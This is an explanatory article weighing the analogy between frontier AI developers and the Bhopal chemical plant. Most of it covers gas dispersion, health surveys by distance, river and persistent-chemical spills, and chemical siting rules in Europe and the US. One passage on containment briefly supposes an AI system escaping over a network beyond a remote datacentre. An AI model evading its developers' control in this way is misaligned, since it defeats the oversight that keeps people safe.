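# Geographic limits of chemical disasters and the wider reach of AI failures

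## What is the chemical-plant analogy for frontier AI, and why does distance matter to it?

The chemical-plant analogy compares companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence with factories that store toxic chemicals. A pesticide reaches farms gradually, but the factory that makes it may keep enough poison in one tank to kill thousands of people in a night. The argument is that an AI company could likewise cause a catastrophe from its own computers, even if the rest of the economy adopts its products slowly. The analogy is based on the accidental gas release at Bhopal, in central India, in December 1984.

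The Bhopal plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide and made a pesticide called Sevin, using a highly toxic chemical called methyl isocyanate. Late on 2 December, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of the chemical. The reaction built up heat and pressure until a safety valve gave way at around one in the morning, and the gas drifted over a sleeping city of about a million people. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that the cooling unit, the scrubber that should have neutralised escaping gas and the flare that should have burned it were all out of use. Counts of the dead differ widely, largely because they stop at different times. *Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987) puts the toll at 1,750 or more, and probably as many as 2,500. The state government of Madhya Pradesh later confirmed 3,787 deaths. Broughton gives about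 3,800 immediate deaths, and cites estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Sambhavna, a clinic that treats survivors, estimates 8,000 deaths in the first weeks and as many again since. The later figures are the hardest to check because many exposed people left Bhopal and researchers lost track of them.

### Frontier AI in plain words

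Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems people build on them. The models' generality is the important part of this definition. A paper for the California State Assembly describes frontier models as advanced AI that can perform a broad range of functions.

A model consists of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, which takes months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. The weights are then stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model or alter it, for instance by removing the developer's safeguards. Most leading developers therefore keep their weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. Others publish their weights, and these open-weight models can be downloaded by anyone and cannot be recalled by their developers.

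A deployed copy is one running instance of a model. Thousands of copies may run at once in different places, all with the same weights and therefore the same flaws. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, while a simple chatbot only returns text to the user.

### The argument and its users

Set out in steps, the analogy makes a short argument:

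1. An industry with customers everywhere can hold a catastrophic hazard at a few sites.
2. The hazard exists at those sites before any customer adopts the product.
3. Slow adoption therefore does not rule out a catastrophe.

Bhopal fits this closely. Farmers bought Sevin and had no need to handle MIC, the deadliest substance in the business. Weak sales did not make the site safe, because the MIC tank was still full. By Broughton's account, the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity in 1984 because crop failures and debt had left farmers with little money for pesticides, and managers were trying to sell the plant.

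When the analogy is applied to AI, the claim that needs the most support is that a system can be hazardous before it is adopted. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "internal deployment" for a system that only its own developer can use. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), outsiders find such use hard to judge because it generates none of the user reports, independent research or press coverage that a product on the market does. Regulators cannot reliably tell which systems are running or whether staff follow the stated safety protocols. Some of these internal systems call on other AI systems, modify code and launch training runs.

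Chemical regulators have long assumed that a chemical can be dangerous before it is sold. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives examples from the United States. A company that wants to test-market a new chemical must first persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and must state the largest quantity it will make and the largest number of people it may expose. Field tests of an unregistered pesticide require a permit. Merely possessing the most dangerous pathogens and toxins requires registration. These are good precedents for looking inside AI companies before release, but they do not establish that an unreleased model can do catastrophic harm. That has to be shown with evidence about models, as toxicologists can show the danger of methyl isocyanate (MIC) by measuring what it does to a lung.

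The conclusion is only that a catastrophe remains possible under slow adoption, with no estimate of how likely one is. Slow adoption would still limit harm that grows with use, such as pesticide poisoning. Broughton cites a figure of at least 22,000 deaths from it in India every year, which is more than most estimates of the total toll of the gas. Lower pesticide sales would reduce those deaths, but would not have emptied the tank that leaked.

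The best-known use of Bhopal in writing on advanced AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, a safety researcher, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, the founder of a data company. They mention it beside Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear accident of 1986, as a disaster that better safeguards could have helped prevent. They list safeguards from older industries, such as double-walled tanks for hazardous substances, control rods in reactors and graded safety levels in biological laboratories, and argue that highly advanced AI may need its own escalating monitoring and containment. Containment here means any barrier that keeps a hazard where it started. For AI, their proposals include cutting the computers off from outside networks. They do not discuss the speed of adoption, so the passage illustrates the numbered argument but does not prove it.

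NDTV's opinion piece *The Fragile Trust We Place In AI Safety* also compares AI to the Bhopal pesticide plant, citing ignored warnings and profit placed above accountability. But one of its examples, AI that decides who gets a job, involves a harm that does depend on wide use.

Nuclear power is a more common comparison for AI than chemical plants. In October 2026 Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, urged AI companies to regulate themselves as the nuclear industry had done, and named the shutdown of an electricity grid or a water system among the harms to fear. A few days later Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, warned of a Chernobyl-like AI disaster in power or financial systems, possibly within a year or so, the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. Researchers mostly borrow engineering discipline from hazardous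 industries. A review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), describes proposals to make developers show that certain risks stay below a threshold set in advance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that risk-management methods from other fields can also be used for general-purpose AI, and lists audits, inspections and redundant defences among the common tools of biosafety and nuclear safety.

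In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, will transform the economy over decades because people and organisations change slowly. They believe people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Against catastrophic risks they favour resilience, the ability of those at risk to withstand a failure and recover from it.

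The chemical-plant analogy conflicts with the essay's claim that benefits and risks arise primarily from deployment rather than from development. If this is right, a model poses little risk until customers use it, so its developer is not much like a plant storing dangerous chemicals. A company's use of its own model is arguably deployment too, but it lacks most of the checks the essay describes, since a developer doesn't need to persuade a hospital board or a regulator before letting a new model work on the company's own code.

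The case for treating AI as a normal technology does not rest on slow adoption alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* accepts that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Its answer to misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on investment in resilience. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that institutions will have to react to impacts nobody can foresee. The chemical-plant analogy therefore challenges this case most strongly on accidents that begin inside an AI developer.

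### The objection about distance

A gas cloud thins as it spreads, so at some distance from any release the air is safe to breathe. Most of the people who died immediately in Bhopal lived in the poor settlement next to the plant. By contrast, an AI model's weights can be copied without altering the original, and the thousandth copy is as capable as the first. An AI agent with a network connection can also act on a computer on another continent much as it acts on one in the same building. Picturing frontier AI as a chemical plant may therefore mislead people into thinking that the danger is local and that they would be safe somewhere else.

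*Superintelligence Strategy* draws the same lesson from Bhopal and Chernobyl, although the two disasters differed in geographic reach. It describes Bhopal by its thousands of deaths and Chernobyl by radioactive contamination that crossed borders. The paper also recommends building large datacentres far from cities, but as protection against military attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rival states may attack a datacentre to stop a threatening project, and remoteness would keep city dwellers out of the crossfire. It would not contain an AI system that had already escaped over a network.

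The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it tends to run together three properties of a failure:

- *Reach* is how far from its origin a failure can do harm. For a gas cloud the measure is kilometres; for software it is connected systems.
- *Severity* is how badly the failure hurts those it touches.
- *Reversibility* is how far, and how quickly, anyone can undo it.

Writers on AI often group severity and reach together. *AI Behind Closed Doors* chose industries for comparison by looking for incidents that have high impact, spread widely and quickly, and are difficult to remedy. A worst case may well have all of these features, but many real failures have only some. The gas leak at Bhopal was terribly severe but did not reach far. Computer worms, which Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, spread through networks around the world and cost billions of dollars without causing deaths like those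 at Bhopal. Much of the remedy was ordinary maintenance, such as better software patching.

Stopping a failure does not always reverse its harm. The release at Bhopal was over by about two in the morning, yet survivors still had damaged lungs and eyes years later, and chemicals from the abandoned site have contaminated the groundwater. Hendrycks and colleagues call the public release of dangerous model weights irreversible because nobody can collect all the copies, although the release by itself injures no one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. A hospital can switch off such a program in a minute, but it can't go back and treat the patients whose infections went unnoticed.

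Software attacks can also damage physical equipment. In one scenario from *Superintelligence Strategy*, hackers make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes until the surges burn out transformers in the power grid. Replacing the transformers can take years, much longer than removing the malicious code.

An AI failure can reach farther than the gas did at Bhopal, but greater reach does not necessarily mean greater harm, so it does not show that the chemical-plant analogy understates the risk from AI. A fault that affects a million computers may delay each owner by only an hour, which is not comparable to mass deaths. The way the harm occurs also differs. MIC harms whoever breathes it, while software has to act through something else, such as a power grid, a hospital, a laboratory or a person who follows its instructions. Anyone who claims that AI could cause mass casualties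 should therefore explain how a failure would get from the computer to the victims. The lack of a poison cloud rules out only one such route, so it does not show that the analogy overstates the risk.

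## How far does a toxic chemical release reach?

A toxic gas that escapes in a single accident usually does its worst harm within a few kilometres. A tank holds a fixed amount of chemical, so the cloud stops gaining gas once the tank is empty. Wind dilutes the cloud with clean air, and some of the gas settles on the ground or reacts with water and other substances. Most poisons do harm only above a minimum dose, and the dose a person receives depends on the concentration in the air and how long they breathe it. At some distance downwind, the cloud passes before anyone can take in a harmful dose. That distance is the practical limit of the cloud, although some gas travels farther.

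The edge of the affected area is less clear for chemicals that cause cancer. Regulators often assume that any dose adds some risk, so where they draw the edge depends on how much added risk they consider acceptable.

Dilution was the main limit on the reach of the methyl isocyanate (MIC) released at Bhopal. Shusterman and Salmon (2025), in *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*, explain that MIC vapour reacts only slowly with moisture in the air, so people in the city breathed mainly unchanged MIC. The humidity that night therefore offered little protection, although liquid water, such as the film covering the eyes and airways, breaks MIC down quickly.

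MIC has to be diluted far more to prevent eye irritation than to prevent deaths. According to *Population Based Long Term Epidemiological Studies*, by the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the only deliberate tests on people involved four volunteers, who breathed the gas for one to five minutes. They noticed nothing at 0.4 parts per million (ppm). At 2 ppm their eyes watered, at 4 ppm the effects were marked, and at 21 ppm they found the gas unbearable. Shusterman and Salmon describe American government experiments in which rats and mice breathed MIC for two hours. At 20 or 30 ppm, animals began to die 15 to 18 hours later. The limit for workers over an eight-hour shift is 0.02 ppm, a thousandth of the lower of those two concentrations. A MIC cloud can therefore irritate people's eyes much farther from the plant than it can kill them.

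### A rough calculation for Bhopal

A standard formula gives a first estimate of how quickly a cloud thins. For gas escaping steadily at ground level, the concentration on the ground directly downwind is

C = Q / (π · u · σy · σz)

where

- C is the concentration, in grams per cubic metre of air;
- Q is the rate of release, in grams per second;
- u is the wind speed, in metres per second;
- σy ("sigma-y") is the sideways spread of the plume, in metres;
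- σz ("sigma-z") is its upward spread, in metres;
- π is the usual 3.14.

The denominator measures how much air dilutes the gas each second. A faster wind brings more air past the leak, and a wider or taller plume has mixed with more of it. The two spreads are standard deviations, because the formula treats the concentration as a bell curve that peaks in the middle of the plume and falls towards its sides and top. The formula would have 2π instead of π for a plume well above the ground. For a plume at ground level, the ground reflects the lower half of the gas back upwards, which doubles the concentration.

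Both spreads grow with distance, at a rate that depends on the weather. On a clear, calm night the ground cools, and cold air settles under warmer air. Little then rises or sinks, so a gas cloud stays low. For a city on such a night, the meteorologist Gary Briggs proposed these values in 1973, with x as the distance downwind in metres:

σy = 0.11x / √(1 + 0.0004x)

σz = 0.08x / √(1 + 0.0015x)

Shusterman and Salmon put the Bhopal release at about 40 tonnes over 90 minutes, or 7,407 grams per second. At 1 km, σy is 93 metres and σz is 51 metres. Assuming a wind speed of 2 metres per second, the formula gives 0.25 grams of MIC per cubic metre, which is about 107 ppm (1 ppm of MIC is about 2.33 milligrams per cubic metre).

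| Distance downwind | σy | σz | Concentration | Comparison with the volunteer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 93 m | 51 m | 107 ppm | Five times the unbearable level |
| 5 km | 318 m | 137 m | 12 ppm | Between marked effects and unbearable |
| 10 km | 492 m | 200 m | 5 ppm | Marked effects |

The concentration falls ninefold between 1 and 5 km, but only by a little more than half between 5 and 10 km. Near the plant, both spreads grow in proportion to distance, so doubling the distance cuts the concentration to roughly a quarter. Farther out they grow more slowly, so doubling the distance only halves it. Taken literally, the formula gives a concentration of 1 ppm about 46 km from the plant.

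That last figure is not credible. The release lasted 90 minutes, and in that time a wind of 2 metres per second travels less than 11 km. Beyond that distance, the leak has stopped by the time the gas arrives, so the cloud also thins along its length, which the formula does not account for. Gas would take more than six hours to travel 46 km. By then the sun would be rising, and air mixes far more over warm ground than over cold ground. The experiments behind coefficients of this kind also did not extend much beyond 10 km. The formula is a reasonable guide for the first few kilometres, but it overestimates the gas concentration beyond about 10 km.

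The concentrations are uncertain even near the source. Some researchers put the release at 27 tonnes, which would lower the three concentrations to about 72, 8 and 3.5 ppm. Halving the assumed wind speed would double the concentrations. Nobody has the weather records needed to resolve this uncertainty, and *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters* describes the computer models of the Bhopal plume as very imprecise because local data are lacking.

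The formula also models the plume as a straight, narrow strip. At 5 km from the plant, a person standing 640 metres to one side of the strip's centre would be exposed to about a seventh of the concentration at the centre. Within 10 km of the plant, the strip with more than 1 ppm covers about 13 square kilometres. Jain and Mishra estimate in *Health Effects of the Toxic Gas Leak* that the real cloud affected about 40 square kilometres. A shifting wind would account for some of the difference, because on nearly calm nights a plume wanders, exposing more places for less time each.

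A more serious omission is the weight of the cloud. The formula assumes that the gas was no heavier than air and escaped at ground level, but it came out of a vent 33 metres up. In *Bhopal atmospheric dispersion revisited*, Havens and colleagues (2012) argue that the gas was also heavier than earlier modellers had assumed, because they left out the mist of liquid and solid particles that the reactions in the tank would have produced. Havens and colleagues estimated the amount of mist from Union Carbide's investigation and simulated the release under several wind conditions. In the worst case, with a slow wind and a dense mist, the simulated concentrations on the ground were at least ten times higher than any published before.

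In the simulation by Havens and colleagues, the plume rises to about 41 metres and then sinks, and air with 40 ppm of MIC first reaches the ground about 410 metres downwind. This fits the fact that people just beyond the plant's boundary suffered much more than people inside it. The simulated concentration at ground level is about 1,000 ppm in some places, which they find easier to reconcile with the number of deaths. The simple formula gives 1,000 ppm only within about 270 metres of the leak, where the most concentrated gas in their simulation was still overhead.

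The objection mainly changes the estimate of severity near the plant. A heavy cloud mixes slowly with the air above it, so it may stay dangerous for longer than the formula predicts. But its mass is finite, and it still thins as it spreads.

### How health varied with distance at Bhopal

One model that used wind data gives results similar to the simple calculation. Shusterman and Salmon report that it estimated exposure at above 25 ppm in the worst-hit zones, 8 to 19 ppm in "badly affected" zones, 1.5 to 4 ppm in "moderately affected" zones and below 1 ppm in the least affected. Both models depend on guesses about the same night's weather, so their agreement is weak support and the health surveys matter more.

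The earliest study came within two weeks. Andersson, Kerr Muir and colleagues (1988), in *Exposure and response to methyl isocyanate*, went door to door and examined 379 people in eight groups of houses where the gas had passed, and 119 people in two similar neighbourhoods 14 and 17 km from the plant. They divided the number of dead in the households they visited by the total number of people dead or examined. By this measure, 37% had died in the worst-hit group of houses, 28% and 25% in the next two, and nobody in the two least affected. Nobody within several kilometres of the two distant neighbourhoods reported symptoms of gas exposure.

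Deaths were most common close to the plant and to its south-east. No one more than a kilometre to the north died, but people there had burning eyes and coughs even though a light wind was blowing from the north. A heavy cloud would behave this way because it spreads outwards under its own weight as well as drifting with the wind.

Andersson and colleagues also asked how long people had stayed in the gas. The average time was about the same in places with deaths as in those without. This suggests that some neighbourhoods lost so many more people because their location exposed them to more concentrated gas. However, the survey was small and hurried. The teams may have favoured the worst-hit houses, and they could not count families with no survivors.

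Hospital admissions were similarly concentrated near the factory. *Effects of toxic gas inhalation on respiratory system in Bhopal gas victims* (Misra, 1990) describes 978 people admitted to the city's Gandhi Medical College. Of these, 733 lived within 1 km of the factory, 127 lived between 1 and 2 km away, and 118 came from farther away. Calculating the risk at each distance would also require knowing how many people lived in each ring. The figures exclude everyone who died before being admitted.

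The official death figures need more careful interpretation. ICMR collected municipal and burial-ground records for 3 to 6 December and found 831 deaths. Of these, 714 were in two of the city's 56 wards, which held about 4% of its people. The 20 wards that ICMR classed as unaffected had two deaths among more than 310,000 residents. ICMR then sorted the affected wards into three zones, with average death rates of 22, 1.33 and 0.2 per 1,000 people.

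ICMR had no measurements of exposure and drew the zones from the death rates themselves, as Dhara and Acquilla (2013) point out in *Regarding distance of residence in 1984 may be used as exposure surrogate*. The severe zone therefore has the highest death rate by definition, and those rates can't prove that the harm fell as exposure fell. The raw ward counts are better evidence, because most of the recorded deaths were in two wards and the method did not guarantee that result. These counts are still incomplete. ICMR's own estimate is that about 2,000 people died in the first three days, more than twice the number in the records.

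In *Respiratory morbidity 10 years after the Union Carbide gas leak at Bhopal*, Cullinan, Acquilla and Dhara (1997) avoided this circularity by choosing their zones in advance. They drew rings at 2, 4, 6 and 8 km around the factory and added a comparison area outside the city. They interviewed 454 randomly chosen adults who had lived in Bhopal in 1984, and used official papers to confirm their old addresses. Among those who reported exposure to the gas, 54% had a chronic cough, compared with 16% of the others, and 84% were short of breath when walking, compared with 54%. Each symptom became less common with distance from the factory.

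People may exaggerate symptoms that they blame on a disaster, so the researchers also measured how well 74 of the participants could breathe out. Only one of the four measures, which reflects the state of the small airways deep in the lungs, varied with distance by more than chance could easily explain. On that measure, 35% of those who had lived within 2 km scored in the bottom quarter (seven people), compared with 29% at 2 to 6 km (nine people), 18% at 6 to 10 km (three people) and none beyond 10 km.

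S. De later found no link between distance from the leak and lung function among patients of the Bhopal Memorial Hospital. He had no addresses from 1984, so he used the location of each patient's registered clinic instead. Dhara and Acquilla replied that the clinics accept patients wherever they live. They were defending a method they had used with Cullinan, but their objection is a good one, because the clinic a patient attends decades later is poor evidence of where that person was on the night of the leak.

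These studies agree that the harm was greatest next to the plant, but they are less clear about how far it reached. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* (McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2023) reports that health officials and researchers treated people within 4.5 km as exposed after the disaster. At that distance, the simple formula gives about 13 ppm in the middle of the plume, which would be very painful to breathe. Jain and Mishra's 40 square kilometres would fit in a circle with a radius of 3.6 km, while McCord and colleagues describe the gas as spreading about 7 km. Together with the lack of reported injuries in the neighbourhoods at 14 and 17 km, these figures suggest that the immediate injuries ended between about 4 and 14 km from the plant, depending on the direction.

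### Did the harm extend to 100 km?

McCord and colleagues argue that the disaster affected people much farther away. They studied people who were in the womb at the time, and there is good reason to expect damage in this group. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that about half of the women exposed in the first three months of pregnancy miscarried. Stillbirths tripled and newborn deaths doubled.

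The researchers used Indian household surveys from 1999 and 2015–16 and a method called difference-in-differences. They tested whether the gap between people born in 1985 and people born in other years was larger near Bhopal than farther away in Madhya Pradesh. This comparison removes the effects of any lasting difference between the places and of anything that affected everyone born in 1985. The remaining difference could be the effect of the gas, provided that the two areas would otherwise have changed in the same way.

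By this test, men born in 1985 within 100 km of the plant were 2.1 percentage points more likely to report having cancer, an eightfold increase. The increase was 6.2 points among those who had never moved. Men born near Bhopal in 1985 also had about two years less schooling and were one percentage point more likely to be out of work because of disability or ill health. Men born between 1986 and 1990, after the disaster, did not have higher cancer rates, and neither did men who had moved, as one would expect if exposure in the womb was the cause.

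The cancer finding nonetheless depends on very few people. Only 17 of the 7,031 men reported cancer, and nobody checked their answers against medical records. The men were born between 1960 and 1990, so only a small fraction were born in 1985, and fewer still lived within 100 km of the plant. An extra 2.1% of such a group can be no more than a handful of men. In the researchers' alternative statistical model, the odds of cancer were 3.36 times the usual level, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 111.8 times. McCord and colleagues say that the size of this estimate means little in a design like theirs, and accept that establishing the link would take systematic screening.

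The researchers chose the 100 km boundary after seeing both the cancer reports and the ratio of boys to girls change at about that distance, so the same data cannot confirm it. The ratio of boys to girls is also weak evidence. Within 100 km, boys made up 64% of births in 1981–84 and 60% in 1985. A fall of this kind can be a sign of stress during pregnancy, but the analysis had only 1,260 births within 250 km of the city, so a drop of four points could easily be chance. The 64% figure also suggests an unusual sample, because boys are normally only slightly more than half of births. The survey interviewed women under 50 in 2015, so the mothers were about 19 at most when they gave birth in 1985, and younger in the earlier years.

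If the gas itself did the damage, the effects should be strongest close to the plant. The disability results fit, since the increase doubled to two points within 50 km. The schooling results show the reverse, since the loss of two years appears when the researchers draw the boundary at 75 or 100 km but disappears when they draw it closer to the city.

The movement of the cloud also makes direct poisoning at 100 km hard to believe. A circle of that radius has nearly 500 times the area of one of 4.5 km and includes people on every side of the city, but the gas moved mainly south. At 2 metres per second, a cloud would need about 14 hours to travel 100 km. Distant families could have been harmed through fear, lost income or overloaded health services, for example, and McCord and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effects of exposure from those of poor care afterwards. Their study is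 a good reason to look for delayed illness outside the official zone, but it does not show that harmful concentrations of gas travelled 100 km.

### Chemical harm that travels farther

Other chemical accidents have done harm at much greater distances, usually because something other than open air carried the chemical, most often a river. Gas in the open can spread sideways and upwards as it drifts, but a river's banks and bed confine a spill. Once the spill has spread across the channel, it thins mainly by stretching out along the current and mixing with water from tributaries.

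Shusterman and Salmon describe a spill in California in July 1991, when a freight train derailed on a bridge over the upper Sacramento River near the town of Dunsmuir and released about 74,000 litres of metam sodium, a chemical for treating soil. In water this breaks down into methyl isothiocyanate, which differs from MIC by a single atom. The spill took about three days to reach Lake Shasta, 40 miles (64 km) downstream, and gave off irritating vapour along the way. Estimates of the peak concentration in the air go up to 1.6 ppm. Over five weeks 705 people reported symptoms, and hospitals admitted seven. The spill also killed hundreds of thousands of trout. The river carried the poison much farther than the air would have, but most of the people who reported symptoms lived in Dunsmuir, near the spill.

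On 1 November 1986, a warehouse belonging to the company Sandoz burned at Schweizerhalle, beside the Rhine near Basel, Switzerland. It held more than 1,300 tonnes of pesticides and other chemicals. The smoke was a local problem, and people in Basel stayed indoors for a few hours. But water from the firefighters' hoses washed up to about 30 tonnes of chemicals into the river. The poison killed no people, but it killed eels for some 400 km downstream, and waterworks as far away as the Netherlands stopped taking water from the Rhine.

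The cyanide spill at Baia Mare in northern Romania went even farther. On 30 January 2000, a dam gave way at a plant that used cyanide to extract gold from old mining waste. About 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water, containing an estimated 50 to 100 tonnes of cyanide, ran into local streams. It then flowed down the Someș and the Tisza, through Hungary and Serbia, and into the Danube. Traces reached the Black Sea about four weeks later, roughly 2,000 km downstream. Hungarian authorities estimated that the spill killed more than 1,200 tonnes of fish, but again there were no human deaths.

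All of these spills involved tens of tonnes of chemicals, much like the 40 tonnes at Bhopal, so quantity does not explain why one release crossed three countries while another stayed within a single city. The releases that travelled farther did not kill more people. People cannot avoid breathing, and the gas at Bhopal arrived while they were asleep. Towns downstream of a river spill usually have hours or days of warning and can close their water intakes until the poison has passed.

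The groundwater contamination at Bhopal has spread slowly and not very far, but it has lasted for decades. It probably comes from waste that the plant buried or left in ponds while it operated, including solvents, pesticide residues and heavy metals. Rain washes these into the soil, and groundwater carries them slowly to wells in the surrounding neighbourhoods. McCord and colleagues link the contamination to the MIC leak, but MIC is an unlikely source because liquid water destroys it quickly. People can escape the contamination by moving a few kilometres away, but families who stay may drink it for years, and cleaning an underground water source is much harder than waiting for a cloud to disperse.

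Some chemicals last so long that distance gives little protection from them. PCBs, once common in electrical equipment, and the insecticide DDT can survive for years in soil and water. They evaporate in warm places, drift with the wind and condense in cold ones, so they have accumulated in the Arctic, thousands of kilometres from most of the factories and farms that used them. Under the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty restricting such chemicals, a chemical is considered able to travel long distances by air if half of it takes more than two days to break down there. In that time, a light wind of 5 metres per second covers more than 850 km.

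Persistent chemicals such as PCBs thin out in the air and the sea, but they can still cause harm far from their source because they build up again in animals. PCBs dissolve in fat, and animals cannot easily get rid of them, so concentrations rise at each step of the food chain, from fish to seals to the people who eat seals. In the 1980s, researchers found several times as much PCB in the breast milk of Inuit women in northern Quebec as in that of women in southern Quebec. This kind of pollution usually comes from many sources over decades rather than from an accident at one plant.

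Trade can also carry a poison around the world without diluting it. In 2006 a government laboratory in Panama made cold medicine with what it believed to be glycerine, a harmless syrup. The barrels actually contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous industrial solvent. A factory in China had sold it under a false name, and it had reached Panama through traders in Beijing and Barcelona. The medicine killed at least 100 people. A few spoonfuls of the solvent would have been harmless in a river, but each bottle delivered its dose intact to whoever took the medicine, however far they lived from the factory. Once investigators had found the cause, though, the authorities could recall the remaining bottles.

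The rule that most victims live near the plant therefore holds for one kind of chemical harm, the sudden release into open air of a substance that injures people quickly and only at high concentrations. Planning distances around chemical plants are meant for this kind of accident, and Bhopal is the worst example. The rule fails when a river confines the chemical, when the substance lasts long enough to build up in food, or when someone packs it into a product and ships it. Even then, the total amount of the chemical limits the harm, because cyanide that has reached the Black Sea has left Romania, and a barrel of solvent can fill only a limited number of bottles.

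## How well do siting rules, buffer zones and evacuation limit the harm?

Distance protects people only if they are already far from the plant when the gas escapes. At Bhopal, 86% of the deaths that ICMR found in official records were in two of the city's wards. If those wards had been empty, the gas would have crossed mostly vacant land while it was most concentrated. Governments can keep people away from a plant in advance by controlling where companies put hazardous sites and what anyone builds beside them. Once an accident begins, they can only warn people and tell them to leave or stay indoors.

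Siting rules failed at Bhopal long before the leak. Broughton reports that the city had zoned the land for light industry and commerce. The authorities first approved the plant only to mix fairly small quantities of pesticides from ingredients made elsewhere. The company later began making the ingredients on the site, including methyl isocyanate (MIC), a more hazardous operation than the zoning was meant for. Poor families built homes right up to the plant's boundary. In 1984, a few months before the leak, the state government began giving such settlers legal rights to the land they occupied.

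### Safety distances in Europe

The European Union's main law on chemical accidents is the Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. The original 1982 law had no rules on land use. The EU added them in 1996, and the preamble cites Bhopal and a gas explosion in Mexico City two weeks before Bhopal as evidence of the danger of hazardous sites close to homes.

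Article 13 of the directive applies when a company wants to open a hazardous site or change an existing one, and when anyone wants to build nearby if the new building could make an accident more likely or its consequences worse. Over the long term, governments must keep "appropriate safety distances" between hazardous sites and homes, public buildings, recreation areas and, as far as possible, major transport routes. Where a site is already too close, governments can require extra technical precautions instead. The directive gives no figure in metres, so each country works out its own distances.

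Britain has kept this system since leaving the EU. Its safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), draws three zones around each major site. For most sites, the boundaries depend on the chance that a typical resident would receive a "dangerous dose" in a given year. Such a dose severely distresses everyone exposed, sends some to hospital and kills about 1%. The chance is 10 in a million at the edge of the inner zone, 1 in a million at the edge of the middle zone and 0.3 in a million at the edge of the outer zone. HSE assumes that the site holds as much of each chemical as its permit allows, and accounts for local weather and the shelter that buildings provide.

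If 1,000 people lived at the edge of the inner zone, one of them would receive a dangerous dose every 100 years on average, compared with one every 3,300 years at the edge of the outer zone. These averages can be misleading because a plant may injure nobody for decades and then hundreds of people in one night. HSE therefore gives extra weight to the possibility of many casualties when it assesses a proposal.

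What people may build near a hazardous site depends on how many people would be there, how vulnerable they are and how easily they could get away. The zones around large petrol stores are a simple example because they have standard distances, measured from the wall built around the tanks to catch spills. HSE revised these distances after the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London.

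| Zone | Distance | What HSE would normally accept |
|---|---|---|
| Development proximity zone | Up to 150 m | Only places that people do not normally occupy |
| Inner | 150–250 m | Low-rise workplaces with fewer than 100 people per building, car parks, minor roads, one or two houses |
| Middle | 250–300 m | Also up to 30 homes at low density, hotels with up to 100 beds, medium-sized shops, motorways |
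| Outer | 300–400 m | Also larger housing estates and smaller schools, but no large schools, large hospitals or big stadiums |

Petrol endangers people mainly through fire and explosion, whereas the toxic gas methyl isocyanate (MIC) killed people more than a kilometre from the Bhopal plant. A 400-metre buffer zone would be far too small for a gas like MIC, and zones around stores of toxic gas can be several times wider.

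HSE can only advise. A local planning authority must consult it about most significant building inside the zones, but may weigh the danger against the need for homes or jobs and approve a project anyway. HSE can then ask a government minister to take over the decision, though it says this is very rare in England and Wales.

### Worst-case distances in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program regulates sites that hold more than a threshold amount of listed chemicals. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) explains that a company must analyse its worst-case release, review its accident history, plan with local emergency services and file a summary with the agency.

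The analysis is deliberately pessimistic. For a toxic gas, the company must assume that everything in its largest tank or pipe escapes within 10 minutes, into very stable air with a wind of only 1.5 metres per second. The company may count passive barriers, such as an enclosure around the tank, but not equipment that needs power or an operator. The scrubber and flare at Bhopal would therefore not have counted, and they gave no protection on the night of the leak.

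The company then calculates the endpoint distance, which is how far the chemical travels before it thins to the concentration that EPA treats as the limit of serious harm. That concentration is about 0.5 parts per million (ppm) for MIC. The company draws a circle with that radius around the site and estimates how many people live inside it. A cloud drifts mainly in one direction, so a single accident would reach only part of the circle.

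EPA's calculation tool never gives a distance above 25 miles (40 km), because simple models become unreliable that far out. The cap does not mean that the air beyond it is always safe. The formula in the previous section gives 1 ppm of MIC at 46 km, twice EPA's limit, so by that method the distance for a release the size of Bhopal's would exceed the cap, although the formula overestimates concentrations that far out. The worst-case circle helps decide which sites need attention and who should have an emergency plan, but it predicts casualties poorly.

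EPA has no general power to stop people from building homes in the area a chemical release could reach. American cities and counties control land use, mostly through zoning, and some do so very loosely. Houston, a centre of the country's petrochemical industry, has no conventional zoning.

The federal programme gives companies a reason to value empty land. EPA applies its lightest requirements to a process if no homes, schools, hospitals or other public places lie within the worst-case distance and no accident has had consequences outside the site in the past five years. But a company can lose this advantage if someone else builds a house within that distance.

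### The 2026 proposal to loosen the American rules

The programme's requirements have changed with each recent administration. EPA tightened them in 2017, removed or weakened some of the changes in 2019 and restored many of them in 2024, according to its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). In February 2026 the agency proposed to loosen the requirements again.

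EPA argues that parts of the 2024 rule duplicate other regulations and that no specific data show they reduce accidents. It estimates that the proposal would save about $235 million to $240 million a year. About $169 million of that would come from no longer requiring companies to adopt certain safer technologies, which can reduce the amount of gas that could escape.

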